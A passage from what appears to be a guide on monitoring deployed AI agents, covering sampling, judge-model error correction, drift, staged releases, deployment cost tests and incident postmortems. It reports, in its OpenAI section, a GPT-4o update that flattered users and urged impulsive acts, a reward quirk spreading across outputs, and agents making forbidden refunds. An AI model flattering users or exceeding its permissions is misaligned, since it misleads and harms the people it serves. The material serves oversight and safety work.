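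| Corrections by staff | Errors in cases the agent hands over | Runs that no member of staff sees |

Each measure should be a rate, such as reversals per 100 refunds, because a storm increases the number of refunds as well as the number of mistakes. Staff should count each complaint under the date of the original run. Complaints can arrive a week after the run, so the most recent days look better than they were.

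Customer satisfaction would be a poor main measure. A customer who receives a forbidden refund will probably give the agent a high rating.

### Sampling live runs

All of these measures depend on somebody noticing a mistake, so staff also need to review runs that nobody has questioned. A random sample gives a fair estimate of the overall failure rate. Reviewing the riskiest runs, such as those that move money, finds more of the serious failures in the same time.

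Staff can review every high-risk run and still estimate the overall failure rate if they weight the results correctly. Suppose an agent completes 1,400 runs a week, of which 140 involve a refund or cancellation. Staff review all 140, plus a random 140 of the other 1,260. They find 14 failures among the refund and cancellation runs and two among the others. The unweighted failure rate is 16 in 280, or 5.7%. But each of the randomly sampled runs represents nine, so the estimated total is 14 + 2 × 9 = 32 failures in 1,400 runs, or 2.3%.

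Reviewers should score these runs from the trace and the booking database, using the same definitions of success and severity as the pre-release tests. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the live results are worse than the test results.

### Correcting a judge model's reading

A judge model can score far more runs than staff can, but the share it flags is not the failure rate. Suppose an audit against human labels has measured the judge's sensitivity (its catch rate) and its specificity (1 minus its false-alarm rate). The judge flags some of the wrong runs and some of the correct ones:

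flagged share = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true failure rate gives

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge flags 8% of runs, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the true error rate is (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 4%. In 1,000 runs, 40 are wrong and the judge flags 32 of them. It also flags 48 of the 960 correct runs, so most of its 80 flags are false alarms. Epidemiologists use this formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

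The result depends heavily on the specificity. With the same 8% flagged, a specificity of 0.97 would mean a true failure rate of 6.5%, and 0.93 would mean 1.4%. To measure a specificity of 0.95 to within two percentage points, staff need labels for about 460 correct runs. If the flagged share falls below the assumed false-alarm rate, the formula gives a negative failure rate, so either the audit no longer applies or the sample is too small.

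### How many runs reveal a change

Suppose the failure rate is normally 2% and the airline wants to know if it has doubled. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alert when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of an alert if the rate has reached 4%. With p₀ as the old rate and p₁ as the new one, the number of runs it needs is approximately

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

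The constants, 1.645 for the 5% and 0.84 for the 80%, come from the normal distribution. For a rise from 2% to 4%, n is about 390 if the scoring is perfect. The system should send an alert if 13 or more of the 390 runs fail, since about eight would normally fail.

At 200 requests a day, the agent produces 390 runs in two days. But if staff can score only 20 runs a day, scoring all 390 takes almost three weeks, and by then the higher failure rate has caused about 80 extra failures.

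A judge can score every run, but its errors make a change harder to see. With the sensitivity and specificity above, a rise in the true rate from 2% to 4% raises the flagged share only from 6.5% to 8%. Detecting that increase takes nearly 1,800 runs, or nine days of traffic. An increase in the judge's false-alarm rate from 5% to 6.5% would raise the flagged share by the same amount, so staff should keep labelling some runs by hand every week.

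### Alerts and the authority to act

A test with a 5% chance of a false alert will produce two or three a year if staff run it weekly. Five such tests will produce about 13. Most alerts should therefore start an investigation, and only the most serious should stop the agent immediately. The airline could use these rules:

| Signal | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden cancellation or refund | One confirmed case | Duty manager turns off the tool, and staff take over those requests |
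| Failures in the random sample | 13 in 390 | Engineer halts any release in progress and reads the failed traces |
| Share of refunds reversed | Twice the usual weekly rate | Refund team reviews that week's refunds |
| Share flagged by the judge | A rise from 6.5% to 8% | Staff label a new sample before anyone changes the agent |

One forbidden cancellation is enough because the gate should have made it impossible.

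The duty manager needs the authority to act at night and on weekends without asking permission. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) report in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* that practitioners lack guidance on what to do after monitoring detects an anomaly. The airline should also practise the response. It can restore an old version only if someone has kept the prompt, tools and settings, and restoring it doesn't recover money the agent has already paid out.

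### Sources of drift

Drift is a change over time in inputs, tools or model behaviour that alters a system's results. For example, a provider may update the model, a booking system may start returning dates in another format, or customers may make new kinds of request.

To tell these apart, the builder can run the same test tasks every day with the live model and tools. If the score falls, something in the system has changed. If it holds steady while live failures rise, the requests have probably changed. Staff have to track the failure rate for each type of request separately to recognize a change in the mix, like the one after the storm.

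Some complaints have no single cause. In October 2025, OpenAI investigated reports that its coding agent, Codex, was getting worse. The team found a combination of smaller problems and gradual shifts in behaviour, rather than one large fault (Tibo, 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*). New features, including one that compresses long conversations, encouraged some of those shifts.

Comparing each week with the previous one can miss slow drift. A failure rate that rises by 0.1 percentage points a week goes from 2% to 4% in 20 weeks, and no single week looks unusual. Staff should compare each week with a fixed baseline, such as the month after release.

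*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a harmless example. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. No test had failed, but users had complained that the model was too familiar, and a safety researcher who had seen the word several times asked colleagues to include it in their check. The increase didn't seem alarming, but it grew with GPT-5.4.

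OpenAI found the source of the goblins by splitting live traffic by the personality users had selected. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, which makes the word about 78 times as frequent there as elsewhere. In training, the reward for that personality had favoured answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and the habit had spread to answers without that personality. OpenAI had already started training GPT-5.5 when it discovered this, so it added an instruction to the Codex prompt to suppress the mentions.

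### Releasing a new version in stages

Pinning a version means requesting a specific dated model instead of a name that always points to the newest one. The builder can then test an update before customers receive it. The prompt, the tool definitions and the judge model need fixed versions too. Pinning only postpones a change, since providers eventually retire old models. It also doesn't cover the provider's own servers and software.

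Before changing the system, the builder can run the new version beside the old one without customers seeing it. The new version receives copies of live requests, but the harness discards its replies and blocks it from changing any records. To judge which version is better, staff only need to compare the runs in which the two propose different actions. If they differ on 50 of 1,000 requests, staff review those 50, although both versions could still be wrong on the rest. This method works best for the first reply, because the customer's later messages respond to the old version and don't show how the conversation would have gone with the new one.

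The next stage is to give the new version to a small share of customers. Suppose it fails 4% of the time instead of 2%. If it handles all 200 daily requests, it causes eight failures a day, but if it handles 5% of them, it causes one failure every two or three days. However, 5% is only ten requests a day, so a service this small needs 39 days to collect 390 runs. A service with a million requests a day would collect them in minutes.

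The airline should compare the new version with the old one over the same days, so that a storm affects both. This takes more data, because both failure rates are now uncertain. Distinguishing 2% from 4% requires about 900 runs of each version, or nine days if each handles half the requests. The airline could start with a small share to look for severe failures and then move to an even split. Each customer should stay with one version, since switching in the middle of a conversation would mix the two versions' results.

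### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing a GPT-4o update from ChatGPT four days after starting to release it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's release process had no test for this behaviour, and the results of its other tests generally looked good. The company had also run an A/B test, which gives two versions to different groups of users and compares the results. The users who received the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response.

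The A/B test was badly suited to finding this fault because it relied on signs of approval, such as thumbs-up ratings. The update had also added those ratings to the rewards used in training, which OpenAI thinks probably made the model more agreeable. The test therefore partly measured what the training had just rewarded, and running it longer with the same measure might only have made OpenAI more confident in the update.

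The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and reached everyone the next day. Over the weekend, user feedback and internal signals made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the old model, which took about 24 hours. It has since committed to blocking releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good.

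### Anthropic's three server faults

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three bugs in the software that ran its models. The bugs made some answers worse even though the models hadn't changed, so pinning a model would not have protected customers.

| Fault | Effect | Introduced | First fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | 4 September |
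| Wrong server setting | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, and obvious errors in code | 25 August | 2 September |
| Compiler bug | The most probable token sometimes disappeared from the options | Late August | 4 September |

The routing error initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed its traffic increased that share, which peaked at 16% two days later. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Some were affected much more than average because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server.

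Anthropic had used benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and releases to small groups. It says its tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The compiler bug was also erratic, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. An earlier workaround had hidden the bug, but Anthropic removed the workaround because it believed it had fixed the underlying problem.

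Users' reports revealed the faults, but slowly. The reports began in early August and at first looked like normal variation in feedback. When they surged on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with the traffic change made that day. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users hadn't submitted as feedback. Anthropic now plans to run quality tests continuously on its live systems. Such tests could have exposed the routing error. The airline could do the same with its daily test set, and plot every change to the system on the same chart as complaints.

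### Claude Code in 2026

A similar episode occurred the following spring despite better monitoring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, attributes a month of complaints to three changes in the model's harness and prompt.

| Change | Live from | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
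| Old reasoning deleted after an hour's inactivity | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| Prompt limits on the length of replies | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

Tests had shown that lowering the reasoning effort made results slightly worse and waits much shorter. Anthropic considered this a good tradeoff, but users disagreed. Monitoring can measure both accuracy and speed, but someone still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a faster answer.

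The system was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session. Because of a bug, it did so again at every later turn, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. The code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of automated test. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder for staff to reproduce. Anthropic later had its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

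The prompt change told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more. It passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic then ran a broader set of tests while removing one line of the prompt at a time, and one test showed a 3% drop. Such a drop is easy to miss. For example, detecting a fall in success rate from 80% to 77% would take about 1,140 tasks by the formula above.

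Fortune (2026) reported that some customers had cancelled their subscriptions by then. Anthropic credits users' feedback with exposing the problems. It now tests every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model separately, and has promised gradual releases and waiting periods for any change that could make the agent less capable. More of its staff will use the same version as customers.

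### Official requirements

The EU AI Act requires monitoring for systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Under Article 72, the provider has to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. Under Article 26, organizations that use the system have to monitor it according to the provider's instructions and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

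These duties are not yet in effect for most such systems. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the rules for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Rules for AI in products such as machinery follow in 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 72 is in a different chapter, but the delayed sections also define which systems are high-risk, so the article should have little effect on these systems until those sections apply. Annex III does not list answering airline customers, so the duties probably would not apply to the airline agent even then.

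NIST, the US federal standards agency, published Rao and colleagues' report in March 2026. The report draws on three workshops and 87 papers, and divides monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure is dependable, how people interact with it, security, legal compliance and effects on society. Practitioners told NIST that they lacked trusted standards and often didn't know what to measure. The report sets no requirements itself, but it cites a White House memorandum, M-25-21, which sets continuous monitoring requirements for federal agencies. A private company like the airline has to choose its own measures and thresholds.

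## Choosing the measures a deployment needs

Every safeguard takes money, staff time or the user's patience, and few systems need all of them. A builder can choose by answering six questions about the task and then comparing what each check takes with what it saves.

### Six questions about the task

If the airline agent issues refunds and writes a short summary of each conversation it passes to staff, the two jobs need different safeguards.

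| Question | Refund to a customer | Summary for staff |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone undo the action? | Rarely; the customer would have to return the money | Yes, by correcting the text |
| What does an error cost? | About $150 | About $1 of staff time |
| How many runs are there? | 20 a day | 30 a day |
| Can something check the result cheaply? | Yes; code can compare the amount and dates with the booking | No; someone has to read the conversation |
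| Does a person review it anyway? | No | Yes, whoever takes over the case |
| How long can the user wait? | About a minute | Until someone picks up the case |

Actions that can't be undone need a permission, a gate or a person's approval before they run, while reversible actions can be checked afterwards.

The number of runs affects whether people or software should do the checking. If approving a refund takes three minutes, one person can approve 20 an hour. Approving 20,000 a day would take 1,000 hours of work, so most of the checking would have to be automatic.

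Some results are much easier to check than others. In Pan and colleagues' interviews, teams with coding agents could use compilers and tests to check the results. A team whose agents prepare insurance approvals learned about errors only later, from financial losses or delays for patients.

Waiting time limits the use of retries more than it limits voting, because a harness can request five answers at once but has to make three attempts one after another. In 15 of the 20 systems that Pan and colleagues studied closely, the agent didn't have to respond immediately, and some systems processed requests hourly or overnight. The other five, including voice agents, had to respond in real time.

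When several safeguards would work, Jarmak recommends the simplest one that can detect the error. For a refund, code can check the amount, so staff only have to handle requests for exceptions.

### When a good prompt is enough

A good prompt with occasional review is enough when errors are cheap and a person reads the result before acting on it. The summaries meet both conditions. If staff read 60 of them before launch and find no errors, the error rate is probably below 5%. At $1 per error, the average loss is then at most $0.05 per summary, and checking each summary with a judge model could cost that much. Reading another 20 summaries a month would be a reasonable way to look for a decline in quality.

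The builder should still restrict the agent's permissions and save traces, since both take little work. The model call that writes a summary, for example, doesn't need access to the refund tool.

The answers to the six questions can change even if the system stays the same. Staff might come to trust the summaries so much that they issue refunds without opening the conversation. An error in a summary could then cost $150, and nobody would be reviewing the summaries.

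### A cost test for adding a check

To see whether a check pays for itself, the builder needs six numbers:

- q, the share of runs with an error
- c, the catch rate
- L, the loss averted by catching an error
- k, the cost of running the check once
- f, the false-alarm rate
- h, the cost of a false alarm

An error occurs and the check catches it with probability qc, so the average saving per run is qcL. The check itself costs k on every run. It also raises a false alarm on a share f of the correct runs, which adds (1 − q)fh. The check therefore pays when

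q·c·L > k + (1 − q)·f·h

Suppose 2% of runs have an error. A check costs $0.05 per run, catches 70% of errors, and flags 3% of correct results. Each false alarm costs $4 in staff time. Together, the check and its false alarms cost $0.05 + 0.98 × 0.03 × $4, or about $0.17 per run.

| | Refund | Internal summary |
|---|---|---|
| Loss averted per error caught | $150 | $1 |
| Average saving per run | $2.10 | $0.014 |
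| Average cost per run | $0.17 | $0.17 |
| Net result per run | Gains $1.93 | Loses $0.15 |

At these rates, the check breaks even when an error costs about $12. For refunds, it would still be worthwhile at a 20% catch rate, saving $0.60 per run. False alarms account for $0.12 of the check's $0.17 cost per run, so reducing them would help more than finding a cheaper judge model.

The test doesn't include the cost of building the check. If building it costs $10,000, the airline recovers the money after about 5,200 refunds, which takes eight and a half months at 20 a day. A company with 20,000 refunds a day would recover it in a few hours.

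The numbers also depend on what happens after the check flags a result. The $4 figure applies if a member of staff reviews the flagged refund and leaves it alone when it is correct. Suppose the harness instead returns every flagged refund to the agent, which repairs 75% of the wrong ones and spoils half of the correct ones. The check then loses money, because the saving falls to about $1.58 per run while the cost rises to about $2.26. The cost rises because each false alarm now has a 50% chance of causing a $150 error.

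A second check has fewer errors left to catch. After the first one, 0.6% of refunds are still wrong. If the second check caught 70% of those, it would save $0.63 per run. If it tended to miss the same errors as the first and caught only 15%, it would save less than $0.14 but cost $0.17.

### Losses too large to average

The cost test can wrongly reject a safeguard against a rare, enormous loss. Suppose the agent's credential lets it delete every booking, which would cost a small airline $5 million and force it to close. If this happens once in ten million runs, the average loss is $0.50 per run. A safeguard that costs $0.60 per run would fail the test even if it always worked. At 200 runs a day, the airline would pay about $43,800 a year to avoid an average loss of $36,500. It might still be sensible to pay, as people do for house insurance, because the airline could not survive the loss.

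The airline also can't know that the probability of a deletion is as low as one in ten million. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30 million runs without a deletion, or around 400 years of traffic. If the true probability is one in a million, the average loss is $5 per run and the safeguard is well worth its price.

Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat any decline in their safety scores as a breach of a hard constraint, which good results elsewhere can't offset. They cite a similar limit in aviation, where the US regulator has a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

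For the airline, the best constraint is a credential that can't delete bookings, which costs almost nothing per run. Where the agent does need a dangerous permission, a cap can limit the damage. If the refund tool stops at a total of $5,000 a day, the airline can't lose more than that to wrong refunds in a day, whatever the error rate. The cap also limits losses from errors that come in groups, since one mistake in a policy update could produce dozens of wrong refunds before anyone notices.

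Jarmak recommends extending an agent's authority one class of action at a time. A good record with $50 refunds would justify trying larger refunds, but it wouldn't show whether the agent can be trusted to change passenger names. Some actions would always need a person's approval. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which proposes reliability measures for long tasks, similarly recommends human oversight in proportion to a task's consequences.

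### What builders of deployed systems chose

Pan and colleagues' 2025 study shows which safeguards builders were using. It includes 20 case studies, based on interviews of 30 to 90 minutes, and an online survey with 306 respondents, 86 of whom had a system in production or in a pilot. The number who answered varied by question.

| Finding | Share | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| At most ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey answers |
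| Response times of minutes or longer are acceptable | 66% | 53 survey answers |
| System prompt under 500 tokens | 52% | 33 survey answers |
| People evaluate the results | 74% | 31 survey answers |
| A judge model evaluates the results | 52% | 31 survey answers |
| Fixed rules evaluate the results | 42% | 31 survey answers |
| Workflow with steps defined in advance | 80% | 20 case studies |
| No benchmark of tasks with expected results | 75% | 20 case studies |
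| Prompted models without further training | 70% | 20 case studies |

These teams relied on prompts, but they also limited the damage the model could do. One agent that investigated outages could only write reports for engineers. Some agents with write access worked in a separate environment, where their changes went through rule-based checks before release. Only one of the 20 agents could explore freely, and it too worked in a separate environment with strict automated checks.

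Every case-study team that used a judge model also used human reviewers. In two of the systems, the judge scored its confidence in each response, and experts checked the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the rest.

About 12% of the system prompts in the survey were longer than 10,000 tokens. According to the interviews, long prompts often grow as teams add policies and exceptions.

The percentages are rough. The question about evaluation had 31 respondents, so even if they were a random sample, the true figure behind the 74% could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%. The sample wasn't random, because Pan and colleagues began with teams in their professional network and distributed the survey through events, an online course and social media. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. The researchers also relied on what builders told them and did not audit the systems.

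The study shows what builders did, but not how much each safeguard improved reliability, because it didn't compare similar systems with and without that safeguard. The systems also used models from 2025, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3, so builders may now allow more steps.

Later studies are smaller. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) draws on interviews with 19 people who build products on language models in organizations without dedicated evaluation infrastructure. It describes a gradual move from informal "vibe checks" to systematic evaluation, and attributes many of the difficulties to the nature of language models rather than to poor practice.

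*Read and Ignore* (2026) describes how one institution chose an agent for public services. The institution tested ten models and picked one of the least productive, because none of the files that model wrote contradicted the official records or consisted of boilerplate. It counted contradictions as failures and boilerplate as a drawback, so writing more did not improve a model's standing. A builder who compares models only by completed tasks could easily choose a different one.

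### Whether better models will make this unnecessary

Models are improving quickly, so one argument against building all these safeguards is that the next model may not need them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the results by task length.

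| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautions that better models may not explain the whole increase, because researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports fast progress, and adds that this progress is becoming harder to measure.

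Some teams have already reduced human checking. OpenAI's *harness engineering* describes a team in which people may review code changes but don't have to. The agent reviews its own changes, requests reviews from other agents, and keeps revising until all the reviewers approve. The team has automated its checks, but agents built on the same model may miss the same errors.

Success rates can also rise quickly while failures remain common. Success doubled on the two-to-four-hour tasks, but the failure rate fell only from 77% to 54%. Results varied by type of work. From August to mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

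The gap between tests and real work may be larger still. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) looks at the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time. An extrapolation from benchmarks gives 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026, but Naam's figures imply only about 12 minutes for real work inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. The comparison is uncertain because some of the tasks researchers delegate may be impossible, and benchmarks exclude such tasks.

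More output also requires more checking. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's researchers complained about "AI slop" and the agents' research judgment. In October, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three of the manuscripts after finding a sign error and revised 14 others.

The opposing view is that a system must be designed for reliability, however good its model is. In the Princeton tests, reliability rose much less than accuracy over two years of new models, and gates still raised GPT-5.2's success rate on the airline tasks. Leni's prompt and harness also improved Claude Opus 4.6's results on spreadsheet tasks. Pan and colleagues found that upgrading the model sometimes broke prompts and harnesses built around the older one, so one team kept the old model running beside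 the new one.

Each view seems right about different safeguards. A better model lowers q, and the cost test shows when a check costs more than it saves. In the refund example, that happens when the error rate falls below about 0.16%. At 0.1%, the check would save about $0.11 per refund but still cost $0.17, so the airline should remove it.

Other safeguards address problems that a better model can't solve. An idempotency key prevents a double payment when the network fails, and monitoring can reveal a fault in the provider's servers. A gate may also be worth keeping even when the model very rarely makes errors, because simple code uses very little compute and raises few false alarms if the rule is right.

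Errors may also do more harm as models improve. *Beyond pass@1* points out that more reliable agents can take on longer and more consequential tasks with less supervision, which makes their failures more serious. If the error rate falls to a tenth of its old level but the airline lets the agent approve refunds ten times as large, the average loss per run stays the same.

Falling prices are a reason to check more. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by an average of 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about $0.30 per question in January 2025 to $0.0004 within 18 months. At the average rate, a vote among five answers a year from now would cost less than half as much as a single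 answer today.

Roodman and Bye note that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. The price of a given level of performance also falls more slowly over time, and after two years it falls by a factor of about 4.7 a year. At that rate, five answers next year would cost slightly more than one does today. The estimate applies to a fixed level of performance, so a builder who always moves to the newest model may not spend less. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of agents was worth $2,400 at list prices in October, 62% more than in September.

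Cheaper models also reduce only part of a check's cost. If the $0.05 in the refund example fell 13-fold, the total cost per run would fall from $0.17 to $0.12, because people would still have to handle the false alarms. The check would then break even at an error cost of about $8.70 instead of $12, which is still far too high for the check to be worthwhile on the summaries.
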